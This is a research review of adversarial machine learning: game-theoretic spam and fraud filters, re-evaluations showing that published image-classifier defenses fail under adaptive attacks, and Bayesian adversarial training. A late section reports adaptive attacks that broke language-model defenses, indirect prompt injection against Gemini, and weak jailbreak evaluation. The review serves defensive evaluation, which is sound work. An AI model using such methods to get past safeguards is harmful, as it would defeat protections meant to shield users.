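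A similar result holds in the games that researchers use to study altered images. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) shows that, in its version, for any deterministic classifier there is a randomized one with a lower worst-case risk. As with the two filters, the defender takes a classifier, finds the best attack on it, trains a second classifier to do well against that attack, and switches between them at random. The paper leaves open whether this game has an equilibrium when both sides randomize. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that the game has no duality gap, meaning the lowest loss the defender can guarantee equals the highest loss the attacker can force. A defender who has found the right odds can therefore publish them without raising her worst-case loss, as long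 as she hides each draw.

### Attackers who want different things

The adaptive spammer in the example wants only to get through, by whichever route. Real attackers differ in what they want, and a defender can be unsure about their goals while assuming that each of them sees her defense. This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, give a compact definition:

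- The leader commits to a strategy *x*, which may be a set of odds over her actions.
- Chance draws the follower's type *θ*, which determines his payoffs, with probability *μ*(*θ*).
- The follower sees *x*, though not the action she will draw, and takes the action that is best for his type.
- The leader chooses *x* in advance to maximize her average payoff over the types.

The probabilities *μ*(*θ*) stay fixed, since publishing a filter doesn't change what spammers want, but their attacks still depend on the filter. The attack probability *p*(*a*|*d*) is the total probability of the types for whom *a* is the best response to *d*. This is therefore a response model, and for a defender who moves first, the calculation is the same as in ARA's white-box template.

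Suppose the spammers in the two-route example differ in their goals. For 80% of them, who sell something that needs readable text, a delivered text message is worth ten times as much as a delivered picture. The other 20% value the two equally. The defender tunes the filter to A and publishes it.

A spammer who needs text now compares padding his messages, which has a 10% chance of earning 10, with sending pictures, which has an 80% chance of earning 1. Padding is worth 1 on average and pictures 0.8, so he keeps padding, although he knows that most of his messages will fail. The others switch to pictures. The defender misses 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24% of the spam, the same as under her original fixed model, even though every attacker is now fully informed. She still doesn't know which kind of spammer she will face next, and disclosure has not made that uncertainty less useful to her.

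In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) extended this idea to classifiers in general. Their defender knows the possible attacker types and the probability of each, but not which type she is facing. Both sides know everything else about the game. An attacker of type *i* can send any input *v*. He gains *U*ᵢ(*v*) if the defender misses it and, in the simplest case, nothing if she catches it. She loses what he gains, and false alarms add to her loss.

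The defender's solution is to decide how much she is willing to let each type gain on average, *G*ᵢ, and then to flag each input just often enough to hold every type to its limit. With no gain for a caught attacker, the probability of flagging *v* is the largest value, over all types, of

1 − *G*ᵢ / *U*ᵢ(*v*)

or zero if that is negative. Lower limits mean more false alarms, and she chooses the limits that balance the two. The probabilities of the types matter here, because leaving a generous limit to a type that hardly ever shows up costs her little.

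Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with a data set of 284,807 card payments. They replaced the real frauds with a model fraudster who chooses the amount and keeps it only if the bank misses him. The optimal policy flagged about 90% of €700 payments when blocking a legitimate payment cost the bank 0.6% of its value, and about 10% when it cost 7.4%. By the formula, the first policy limits the fraudster to about €70 on average. A €700 payment gets through one time in ten and a €140 payment one time in two, so he expects €70 either way. Even if he reads the whole policy, he can't find an amount with a higher expected payoff.

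They solve the game in which the two sides choose at the same time, but they prove that the defender's equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy against the worst that each type of attacker can do. They point out that the same holds if the attacker observes her strategy and reacts. The proof assumes that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. That is plausible for a bank that reimburses its customers, but less so for spam, where the sender may make a few cents from a message that costs the recipient's employer much more.

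Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, had earlier dropped the assumption that the adversary's goals are exactly opposed to the learner's, though the goals still conflict. They studied models that predict a number, not a class, when the adversary controls part of the data. The learner has a prior over the unknown parameters of the adversary's goal. They found conditions under which the game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium, and compared the resulting strategy experimentally with the minimax strategy, a Nash equilibrium and ordinary linear regression. In *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego, 2020), the ARA researchers describe this as the only earlier attempt they know of to relax common knowledge.

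The objection to the shared prior in Bayesian games is serious when the players choose at the same time. It is much weaker when the attacker sees the defense, because he can respond to it without knowing what prior led the defender to build it.

A more practical difficulty is computation. According to *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025), finding the leader's best strategy in a Bayesian Stackelberg game is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large instance. Roussillon and Loiseau avoid this problem because their defender can flag as many inputs as she likes, whereas a police force has a limited number of officers to place.

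### Wrong payoffs and missing attacks

The 24% in the example with two kinds of spammer depends on how much more text is worth than a picture to the spammers who need text, which the defender had to guess. She assumed it was worth ten times as much. Those spammers keep using route A as long as the ratio is above eight. If it is actually seven, route A is worth 0.7 to them and route B 0.8, so they all switch to pictures and she misses 80%.

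The defender can protect herself by allowing for her uncertainty about the ratio. Suppose she thinks it could be as low as five. If she runs filter B on a random 8% of messages, text gets through 15.6% of the time and pictures 74.4%. Even at a ratio of five, padding is worth 5 × 0.156 = 0.78 and pictures 0.744, so the spammers who need text stay on route A. She misses about 27% of the spam, three percentage points more than if she had been certain of the ratio and right.

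*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) examines how bad this kind of mistake can get in general. It studies people who change their own data to get a favorable decision, such as loan applicants, and a designer who must commit to one classifier without knowing exactly what the changes cost them. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different cost functions of a broad kind, there is some population on which a classifier that is perfect under one cost does no better than chance under the other. That population is a deliberate worst case, but they also analyze a less extreme one, in which the two classes are round, bell-shaped clouds of points. Even then, a small error in the assumed cost can raise the classifier's error rate by an amount that approaches 50 percentage points as the number of features grows.

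The trouble comes from changes that are nearly free. How far people can move depends on one divided by the cost, so mistaking a cost of 0.01 for 0.02 halves the distance the designer expects them to go. Nor is it always safe to assume that changes are cheaper than they really are. Some of the people who move are good applicants whom the classifier had wrongly rejected, and a designer who overestimates their movement will get them wrong. (A spam filter should suffer less from this, if legitimate senders don't edit their mail to get past it.)

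Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing a set of plausible costs and minimizing the worst-case loss over that set. Running filter B on 8% of messages does roughly this for ratios of five and up. The guarantee holds only if the true cost is in the set.

The defender's list of attacks is limited in the same way, and mistakes there are worse. Suppose a spammer can also write one innocent sentence and link to a web page that carries the advertisement, and that both filters miss 95% of such messages. Call this route C, and suppose the defender hasn't thought of it. However broad her distribution over the spammers' goals, each simulated spammer picks the better of A and B, so route C has probability zero under every defense she considers. A real spammer who reads the filters finds it, and the coin flip doesn't help because either filter would probably miss his message. Vorobeychik and Li also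 mention this case, in which an attacker who knows both classifiers can find an input that both get wrong and so succeeds every time, whatever the odds of each classifier being used.

A minimax defender has the same problem, because the maximum in the chain of inequalities covers only the attacks on her list. Adding an attack can raise that maximum but never lower it. A Bayesian defender could reserve some probability for unlisted attacks, but to choose a defense she would also need to know how much each defense would lose to them. Uncertainty about the attacker's goals leads her to spread probability over the attacks she can describe, but it doesn't help her identify the ones she has left out.

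Bollini and colleagues studied whether a leader could instead learn about her attackers from experience, by playing many rounds without knowing any type's payoffs. Earlier work on learning in these games assumed that she knows them all. Bollini and colleagues consider this unreasonable for security, because she would have to know the target preferences of every possible attacker. They measured regret, which is how much less total payoff she gets than someone who knew the game and always played the best strategy.

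If the defender sees only what the attackers do, her regret can be enormous. When payoffs take *L* bits to write down, there are games in which any learning method has a regret on the order of 2<sup>2*L*</sup>, or about 2<sup>64</sup> for 32-bit numbers. In these games the good strategies lie in a tiny region, and every strategy outside it produces the same behavior, so she gets no information about where the region is. If she also learns each attacker's type after the round, a method by Bollini and colleagues keeps regret growing with only about the square root of the number of rounds. Their bad cases are artificial, and real spammers may be far easier to learn about. But a mail provider is normally in the harder of the two situations, because it sees the message and not the sender's motives.

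### Beliefs about beliefs

An attacker who can see the defense doesn't have to guess what it is, which makes him easier to model. The defender still has to work out what he wants and what he can do, but she doesn't have to consider his beliefs about her beliefs.

If the spammer can't see the filter, the defender has to guess how many steps ahead he has reasoned. Suppose she expects 80% of spammers to use route A and tunes the filter to A. A spammer who foresees this uses route B. A defender who foresees that tunes to B and expects to miss only 10% of the spam, but a spammer who foresees this too goes back to route A. The right filter therefore depends on whether the spammer has reasoned an odd or even number of steps, and a defender who is off by one misses 80% of the spam.

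This is also why a defender might not find probabilities for ACRA that still match the attackers' behavior once they respond to her defense. In the two-route example, spammers use B if her probabilities lead her to tune to A, and they use A if she tunes to B. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose between the routes with even odds.

Rios Insua and colleagues relate the regress to level-*k* thinking in economics, where *k* is the number of steps a player reasons ahead. They advise ending the regress with a vague distribution, which is a reasonable way to finish the calculation but does little to help the defender choose a filter in the two-route example. If she considers every belief the spammer might have about her filter equally likely, she expects him to use each route half the time. That is the least favorable prior, under which her two filters and the coin flip do equally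 well in expectation.

Attackers often see part of a defense. In ARA's gray-box template, the attacker sees the defender's decision and has to infer her private information from it, such as the parameters of a filter whose design is public. To do that, he needs beliefs about how her decisions depend on that information. To predict his attack, she needs beliefs about his beliefs, so the regress starts again. The result of a coin flip is also private information, but it doesn't restart the regress, because once the odds are published, neither the attacker nor anyone else can infer anything more about the next flip.

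A defender may not be able to keep her classifier secret for long. Vorobeychik and Li prove that if she can efficiently learn to classify her data, an attacker who sees enough of her classifier's decisions can efficiently learn a copy of it, as accurate as he likes. Randomization limits how accurate his copy can be. If she runs one of two classifiers with probability *q* and the other with probability 1 − *q*, his best copy still gets a share Δ × min(*q*, 1 − *q*) of her decisions wrong, where Δ is again how often the two disagree. In their experiments on the Enron emails, with classifiers trained on separate halves of the features, randomizing made the copies less accurate, but the advantage faded as the defender trained on more mail and her two classifiers became more alike.

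A defender may not know whether an attacker is watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies this problem for security forces that assign guards or patrols at random. Under a restriction that many such problems satisfy, any strategy that is optimal against an attacker who has watched the defender is also an equilibrium strategy against one who hasn't. The defender can then plan as if she is being watched, whether or not she is. Much of this no longer holds if the attacker can strike several targets at once.

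In the two-route example, likewise, the coin flip is right whether or not the spammers can see the odds, as long as they think strategically. This equilibrium argument doesn't cover spammers who choose their route out of habit. If more than 62.5% of all spammers choose by habit, and 80% of those habitually pad, the defender still misses less spam by tuning to A than by flipping the coin.

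## What happened when defenses were attacked by people who knew them?

In the two-route example, the defender knew how much spam each filter would miss on each route. A real defender has to measure these rates. The worst case is the hardest to measure because she first has to find the attack that causes it. If she tries only weak attacks, she will think her defense is better than it is. Researchers who built defenses, mostly for image classifiers, made this mistake for years. Three studies published between 2017 and 2020 re-tested 32 of their defenses, and 30 failed at least in part.

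### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017, attempts to build networks that classify altered images correctly had mostly failed, so some researchers tried to detect the altered images and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They considered an oblivious attacker (zero knowledge), a limited-knowledge attacker and a white-box attacker (perfect knowledge). The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

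All ten detectors failed against an attacker with perfect knowledge. Since an attacker who can change an image without limit will always succeed, Carlini and Wagner measured how much change was needed. Five detectors did not increase that amount, three increased it slightly, and two increased it only for simple images such as handwritten digits. Even against an attacker with zero knowledge, six did much worse than their designers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. The only detector of the ten that they considered "not completely broken" measured a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty.

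To build several of the detectors, the defender ran a known attack on her own classifier and trained a second network to recognize the altered images. On handwritten digits, two detectors of this type caught about 98% of attacks by someone who didn't know about them. An attacker who knew about them and optimized against classifier and detector together succeeded every time, and had to change the images only about 10% more than if there had been no detector. An attacker with limited knowledge, who trained his own copy on different data, did nearly as well. He fooled the defender's version 98% of the time, the same rate as against an unprotected network he couldn't see.

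A detector like this has an implicit attacker distribution. It puts all the probability on one attack against the undefended classifier and doesn't change when the defender adds the detector, so it is a fixed attacker model. The detectors were good at recognizing the attack they had been trained on, but they did badly because the attacker had no reason to keep using it, as the previous section would suggest.

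The designers had mistaken quirks of existing attacks for properties of all altered images. One detector relied on a statistical difference between altered and ordinary digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the image border, which is almost always blank in that collection and which the usual attacks happened to change. They found no such difference in a collection of color photographs. An attacker who knew about the border could leave it unchanged when altering digits.

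### Hidden gradients, 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* selected defenses more systematically. It covers the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose authors claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. It tested each one under the original paper's threat model. For example, if a defense was claimed to withstand changes of up to 3% of a pixel's range, the new attack stayed within that limit.

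In the usual white-box attack, the attacker computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. The attacker then changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the error, and repeats the process, perhaps hundreds of times. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient useless. Some included operations that have no meaningful gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. The usual attack failed, so the designers concluded that their defenses worked. But images that fooled the network still existed, and an attacker could find them by approximating the gradient another way. Attacks that did this broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

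PixelDefend cleans up each image before classifying it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack and had dismissed an attack through the complete defense as too hard to compute. An approximate version of that attack cut accuracy to 9%. Another defense combined re-encoded pixel values with adversarial training, for a reported accuracy of 80%. A new attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network was never trained on strong attacks.

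The two defenses that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The better-known one, by Madry and colleagues, trains on the strongest attack it can find for each image, which approximates a minimax defense. It still classified 47% of images correctly under attack. The other classified 15% correctly, under attacks that made smaller changes to the images. Its designers had tested it against a proper attack and reported a similarly low accuracy.

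### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests, 2020

These failures changed how researchers tested their work. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) write in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the defenses had improved too, they chose thirteen from three leading conferences, all with claims of white-box security, and took only one when several relied on the same idea. They reported the results for all thirteen.

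They broke all thirteen, in the sense that each did substantially worse than its designers had reported. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply. These four defenses, all tested on the same collection of small color photographs, show how much the results varied:

| Defense | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
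|---|---|---|
| Several networks trained to differ from each other | 48% | 0% |
| Many two-way classifiers combined by an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Blending each image with others before classifying it | about 57% | 44% |
| A separate adversarially trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

The blending defense still scored 44%, but the underlying network had adversarial training and scored 42.5% without any blending. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of the detectors in the last row had done everything right, and at first expected that defense to survive. The designers' mistake was to test it with an attack that raised the scores of all the wrong classes. An attacker needs only one wrong class to score highest, so their attack wasted much of the change it was allowed to make.

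The group of differing networks had seemed robust because the original attack stopped too early, after only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Running the attack three times on each image brought accuracy to 7%, and adding an existing attack of a different type brought it to zero. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the tools for proper tests already existed and that people were using them badly. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack developed against an earlier defense, so their tests were not adaptive in the strict sense.

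They also offer an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem: for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. This is a problem for any test with a fixed list of attacks, and for a defender who optimizes against a fixed attacker distribution, since a defense can have a low expected loss under that distribution merely by stopping the attacks it includes.

### The standard

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, had by then set out how to test a defense. The procedure has three main steps:

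1. State a threat model, which covers the attacker's goals, what he knows and what he can do. Without one, nobody can prove the claim wrong.
2. Fix the defense completely, and release the code and the trained model.
3. Attack the whole defense with full knowledge of how it works, using attacks designed for it, and try as hard as possible to make it fail.

An attack must also stay within the threat model's stated limits to refute a defense's claim. Several simple checks can reveal a faulty attack. Allowing larger changes should never make an attack less successful, unlimited changes should always succeed, and white-box attacks should do better than black-box ones. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, and see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker only to show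 that some defenses failed even then, and they regretted not saying so explicitly.

The assumption of full knowledge comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret that she can easily replace and that the attacker can't work out by querying the system, such as an encryption key or the result of a fresh coin flip.

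An attacker distribution meets neither condition. It is the defender's best estimate of what attackers do, so if it leaks, she can't replace it without making her filter worse. And an attacker who sees enough of the filter's decisions can learn to copy them without seeing the distribution, as Vorobeychik and Li proved. By this standard, a defender who uses ACRA should assume that the spammer knows her attack probabilities.

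The standard does allow some use of beliefs about attackers. Carlini and colleagues want a security product's threat model to describe some realistic adversary, and they accept that a spam detector whose attackers can't see the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. They add that if attacks are unlikely and mistakes under attack do little harm, a defender may not want to give up any accuracy on ordinary inputs. This expected-utility argument requires a probability of attack. A defender can use such probabilities to choose a threat model and decide whether a defense is worth having. Once the defender has chosen a threat model, however, evaluators look for the worst attack it allows.

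### Averages over attacks

The way a tester combines results from several attacks can matter as much as the attacks themselves. Suppose a classifier gets 100 inputs right without an attack. One attack makes it fail on 40 of them, and another makes it fail on a different 40. A defender expects 60% accuracy whether she considers the two attacks equally likely or assumes the worse one. But an attacker with a copy of the classifier can try both attacks on each input and use whichever works. He can then make the classifier fail on 80 inputs, which reduces its accuracy to 20%.

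To put this in symbols, let *f*(*a*(*x*)) be 1 if the classifier is right about input *x* after attack *a*, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

mean<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*a*</sub> *f*(*a*(*x*)) ≤ min<sub>*a*</sub> mean<sub>*x*</sub> *f*(*a*(*x*)) ≤ Σ *p*(*a*) mean<sub>*x*</sub> *f*(*a*(*x*))

In the example, the inequality is 20% ≤ 60% ≤ 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the left-hand quantity, where the attacker picks the best attack for each input. A defender using a fixed attacker model computes the right-hand quantity.

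If the tester averages over attacks, more thorough testing can even make a defense look better. Suppose the tester adds a third attack that works only on the 20 inputs the others missed. Accuracy under that attack alone is 80%, so the average over three equally likely attacks rises to about 67%. But at least one attack now breaks each input, so an attacker who chooses the best attack for each input reduces accuracy to 0%.

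The example is extreme because the attacks don't overlap. If both broke the same 40 inputs, all three quantities would be 60%. Carlini and colleagues say that, in practice, the result for the strongest single attack is often very close to the result for the best attack on each input. Even then, averaging strong attacks with weak ones is misleading. Tramèr and colleagues' final attack reduced the accuracy of the differing networks they tested to 0%, but averaging that result equally with the original attack's would give 24%.

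The 60% failure rate is correct for an attacker who picks one of the two attacks at random, uses it once and never checks whether it works. But an attacker needs little knowledge to do better. Even without a copy of the classifier, an attacker who can submit each input twice could cut the failure rate to 20%.

A Bayesian defender can also get 20% by using a response model that assigns probability 1 to whichever attack works for each input. ACRA partly does this, since its simulated spammers choose a separate edit for each message, but they don't run the finished filter to choose it.

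### Few of these defenses model an attacker

The three studies are strong evidence that a designer's own test, even one the designer calls adaptive, poorly predicts how a defense will do against a determined and informed attacker. The 30 failures out of 32 aren't a failure rate for defenses in general, because two of the studies chose defenses partly for the ideas they illustrated or because they were the earliest of their kind. This objection applies less to the ICLR set, where seven of nine defenses failed.

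None of the 32 defenses puts probabilities on an attacker's goals, costs or beliefs, as ARA does. The detectors that learned from examples of attacks come closest, because those examples act as a crude, implicit distribution over attackers. One of the thirteen defenses from 2020 resembles ACRA in a different way, because it is a generative classifier. It scores each class partly by how well it can reconstruct the input under that class, much as naive Bayes estimates how likely a message would be if it were spam. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms in its score mattered much, and an attack on that term brought accuracy below 5%. Because this classifier has no model of the attacker, its failure is not evidence about whether such a model would have helped.

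An image has too many possible alterations to try them all, and most of the bad tests failed because they searched poorly. A test of ACRA could instead try every one-word edit, and hidden gradients would not interfere with that search.

The need to attack the system that the defender deploys does carry over. Several of the failed tests had left out part of the defense or optimized something that didn't match the attacker's goal. The published test of ACRA has a similar fault, and the test of the later defenses by Arce and colleagues may have it too. The record is a good reason not to treat the published accuracy of these defenses as a worst case, though it doesn't suggest that they would collapse under a proper test.

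### Since 2020

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the same three studies and finds that there is still no defense that is scalable, provably secure and robust in practice against the attacks that matter for deployed systems. Adversarial training still holds up in adaptive tests, but it scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and doesn't protect against attacks outside its threat model. Defenses with mathematical guarantees typically cover only very small changes to an input, so a change can fall outside the guarantee and still be too small for a person to notice.

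Testing hasn't become reliable either. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticize mismatched models, unverified code and uneven computing budgets. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers in a neighboring field had made the familiar mistake of testing defenses with fixed attacks. Those defenses are meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data, and attacks with simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more of it.

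Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve recent language-model defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (posted in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026). Their attacks had a success rate above 90% against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Some developers now test their own products against adaptive attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's Gemini team tests its defenses against attacks that take them into account, and remarks that many academic evaluations still don't.

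Adaptive white-box attacks are harder to do well on language models than they were on image models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues give several reasons in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), and repeat them in a 2026 version titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

It is often unclear whether an attack has worked. An image classifier is right or wrong, but "harmful" text has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless, which makes a defense look too weak. A defense that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can look too strong, with a nearly perfect score, because both models miss the same harmful text.

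The set of possible attacks has no clear boundary either. Image researchers usually limit the attacker to small changes, which is artificial but lets them compare defenses. Language model researchers almost always allow any input, so the minimum over *a* in the formula above covers a set that nobody can list.

Searching that set is also difficult. Text is discrete, so gradients are much less useful than they are for pixels, and Rando and colleagues say that the best attacks often come from human experts. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of safety, since a skilled person might still succeed, than a strong gradient attack failing on an image classifier whose gradients are sound, which is fairly good evidence that the classifier will resist attacks within the stated limits.

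Many companies update their models without announcing it, often to block attacks that somebody has just reported. This is good for users, but the defense can change while researchers are testing it. An attack that fails in March may have worked in February, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has removed the weakness or blocked only the reported version of the attack.

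## Does training against a distribution of attacks beat training against the worst one?

Adversarial training, one of the few defenses to survive adaptive tests, trains a network on the most damaging change the defender can find for each image. Several groups have proposed training on a random sample of attacks instead, because a defender doesn't know which attack she will face. Comparing this approach with adversarial training is a harder test of attacker distributions than the spam experiments, where the baseline was a filter that ignored attackers.

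### Replacing the maximum with an average

Let *β* be the network's weights, *x*ᵢ a training image with the label *y*ᵢ, and *L*(*β*, *x′*, *y*ᵢ) the network's loss on an altered image *x′*, which is high when it considers the correct label unlikely. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

min<sub>*β*</sub> (1/*N*) Σᵢ max<sub>*x′*</sub> *L*(*β*, *x′*, *y*ᵢ)

The maximum covers every version of *x*ᵢ that the threat model allows. To train against a distribution, the defender replaces the maximum with an expected value:

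min<sub>*β*</sub> (1/*N*) Σᵢ E<sub>*x′* ~ *p*(*x′*|*x*ᵢ, *β*)</sub> *L*(*β*, *x′*, *y*ᵢ)

The defender simulates attacks on the current network and repeats the simulation whenever the weights change, so the attack probabilities depend on *β*. This is a response model, so it avoids the main weakness of ACRA, whose simulated spammers never react to the finished filter.

However, if the defender could solve both problems exactly, worst-case training would by definition give the lowest worst-case loss on the training images. Training on a distribution can do better against a fully informed attacker only because real training doesn't meet that ideal. Nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly for a large network, so defenders approximate it with a few gradient steps, and a network may learn to resist those steps but not a better search for attacks. A network that is robust on its training images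 may also be less robust on new ones. And a real attacker may make changes that the threat model rules out.

### From random noise to the worst case

Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, give a formula that covers the whole range between random noise and the worst attack. Their simulated attacker picks a change *ξ* with a probability density proportional to

exp(*γ* *L*(*β*, *x* + *ξ*, *y*))

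if *ξ* is within the size limit, and never picks a larger one. The number *γ* determines how strongly he prefers damaging changes. At zero he picks at random. In the 2025 version of the paper, Ding and colleagues show that as *γ* grows without limit, the problem turns into ordinary worst-case training. They call this attacker Bayesian because the formula has the form of Bayes's theorem, with a uniform prior over changes and the exponential in place of a likelihood. They don't derive it from anyone's goals, costs or beliefs, as an ARA analyst would.

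The value of *γ* matters because most changes to an image are harmless. Suppose 999 changes leave the loss at 1 and one raises it to 5. With *γ* = 1, the attacker picks the damaging change about 5% of the time, and the average loss is 1.2. With *γ* = 3, the attacker picks it 99% of the time, and the average loss is almost 5. Real images have far more harmless changes, so the attacker needs a much larger *γ* to find the damaging ones.

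To train against this attacker, Ding and colleagues developed a sampler called Abram. It keeps a set of simulated attacks and moves each one by small gradient steps that raise the loss, with random noise added at every step. Meanwhile, it adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over these attacks. The gradient it follows for the weights is

E[∇*L*] + *γ* Cov(*L*, ∇*L*)

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the expectation and covariance are over the attacker's choices. The covariance term accounts for his response, since a change in the weights also changes which attacks he prefers.

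Ding and colleagues prove that Abram approaches a random process they can analyze as the number of simulated attacks grows. Under further assumptions, which they call restrictive, this process converges to the best weights exponentially fast. Their proofs cover only simple problems and show that Abram minimizes the average loss, but not that the resulting network withstands a worst-case attack.

They then compared Abram with adversarial training that uses a single gradient step from a random starting point. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs:

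| Attack | Accuracy with Abram | Accuracy with one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| Random draw from the Bayesian adversary | 62.5% | 55.8% |
| Auto-PGD, a strong multi-step attack | 11.2% | 43.7% |

The Bayesian adversary is a weak attacker. It barely affected either network, so Abram's lead in the second row only reflects its higher accuracy on clean images. On handwritten digits, the adversary had no measurable effect on any network. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy on the digits to 78% for the basic version of Abram and 96% for a faster version, compared with 99% for adversarial training. Ding and colleagues conclude that Abram is "overall not as strong as classical optimisation-based heuristics".

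The settings may explain much of this. Ding and colleagues trained with *γ* = 1. At each step they added noise with a standard deviation three to ten times the largest change they allowed, then clipped the result to that limit. Unless the gradients were very large, the noise would have outweighed them, and the network would have trained mostly on randomly speckled images. The experiments therefore show that this attacker distribution is a poor substitute for the worst case, but they don't test a distribution with a large *γ*.

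### ARA at training time

The ARA researchers also moved their attacker model into training, for practical reasons. When a tampered image arrives, a defender using AB-ACRA has to work backward to the possible originals, which takes too long with hundreds of pixels. During training she already has the original, so she only has to simulate what an attacker would do to it. Gallego and colleagues describe this method in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach*. For each training image, the defender

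1. draws the number of steps in the attack from a Poisson distribution, and the step size from a gamma or rescaled beta distribution,
2. takes that many steps in a direction that raises the loss, adding random noise each time,
3. does this against several versions of her network, with weights drawn from a distribution, since the attacker may not know the exact weights.

The random number and size of the steps represent the defender's uncertainty about the attacker, and the different sets of weights represent the attacker's uncertainty about the defender. Otherwise, the noisy steps are meant to sample from the same distribution as Ding and colleagues' attacker with *γ* = 1. The framework also allows mixtures of different attacks, but Gallego and colleagues left these out of their experiment.

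Their training objective does more than average the loss over attacks. It rewards correct answers on both the clean image *x* and the attacked image *x′*, and it penalizes two differences between them. One is the difference in the network's raw scores for each class. The other is the difference between log *p*(*x*) and log *p*(*x′*), where *p* is a probability for the image itself that one can compute from those scores, up to a constant that cancels out. Gallego and colleagues include this last penalty because of Bayes's theorem:

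*p*(*x*|*x′*) = *p*(*x′*|*x*) *p*(*x*) / *p*(*x′*)

If *p*(*x*) and *p*(*x′*) are about equal, so are *p*(*x* | *x′*) and *p*(*x′* | *x*), and the defender can simulate attacks on original images instead of slowly searching for the originals of attacked ones. After training, she classifies each incoming image as it is, averaging the predictions from her sets of weights.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small two-layer network trained for only five passes through 50,000 images. They attacked 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many gradient steps and keeps the total change to the image within a size limit. In their plots of accuracy against attack strength, the ARA version clearly beats both ordinary adversarial training and no defense.

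The "energy gap", the difference in average −log *p* between clean and attacked test images, was 2.204 for the undefended network, 1.763 with adversarial training and 0.070 with ARA training. Since these are differences between logarithms, the undefended network's implied probabilities for clean and attacked images typically differ by a factor of about nine, and the ARA network's by about 7%.

The ARA objective penalizes that difference directly and the other two don't, so this result is less impressive than it looks. It shows that the training achieved one of its aims and that this carried over to new images, but not that the network labels them correctly. A network that gave every image the same scores would have an energy gap of zero and be right about 10% of the time. The gap is also a difference between two averages, so positive and negative differences for individual images can cancel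 out.

The accuracy curves are better evidence, but Gallego and colleagues don't specify how many steps PGD took or which gradient it followed. The deployed classifier averages several networks, so an attacker who knows the defense would follow the gradient of that average. The test attacks may instead have targeted a single network. These details matter because penalizing differences in the scores might flatten the gradients and so hide them from the attack, as several of the ICLR 2018 defenses did.

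The other problem is that the ARA version differs from adversarial training in having random attacks, two extra penalties and a distribution over weights. Any of these could account for the improvement, and Gallego and colleagues didn't test them separately.

### A sampler without a posterior

Adding randomness to adversarial training doesn't necessarily make it Bayesian. In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, Ye and Zhu (2018) put a probability distribution on the attacker's whole altered data set, hoping to prepare the network for stronger attacks than a single worst-case estimate would include. In each round, the attacker randomly draws an altered data set, favoring those with a high loss and a low penalty for alteration. The learner then randomly draws new weights, favoring those with a low loss on the altered data. After many rounds, the learner averages the predictions from the weights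 it has collected.

This procedure is modeled on Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution of two quantities by repeatedly drawing each one given the other. Gibbs sampling requires a single joint distribution that is consistent with both kinds of draw, and Arce and colleagues proved that none exists here.

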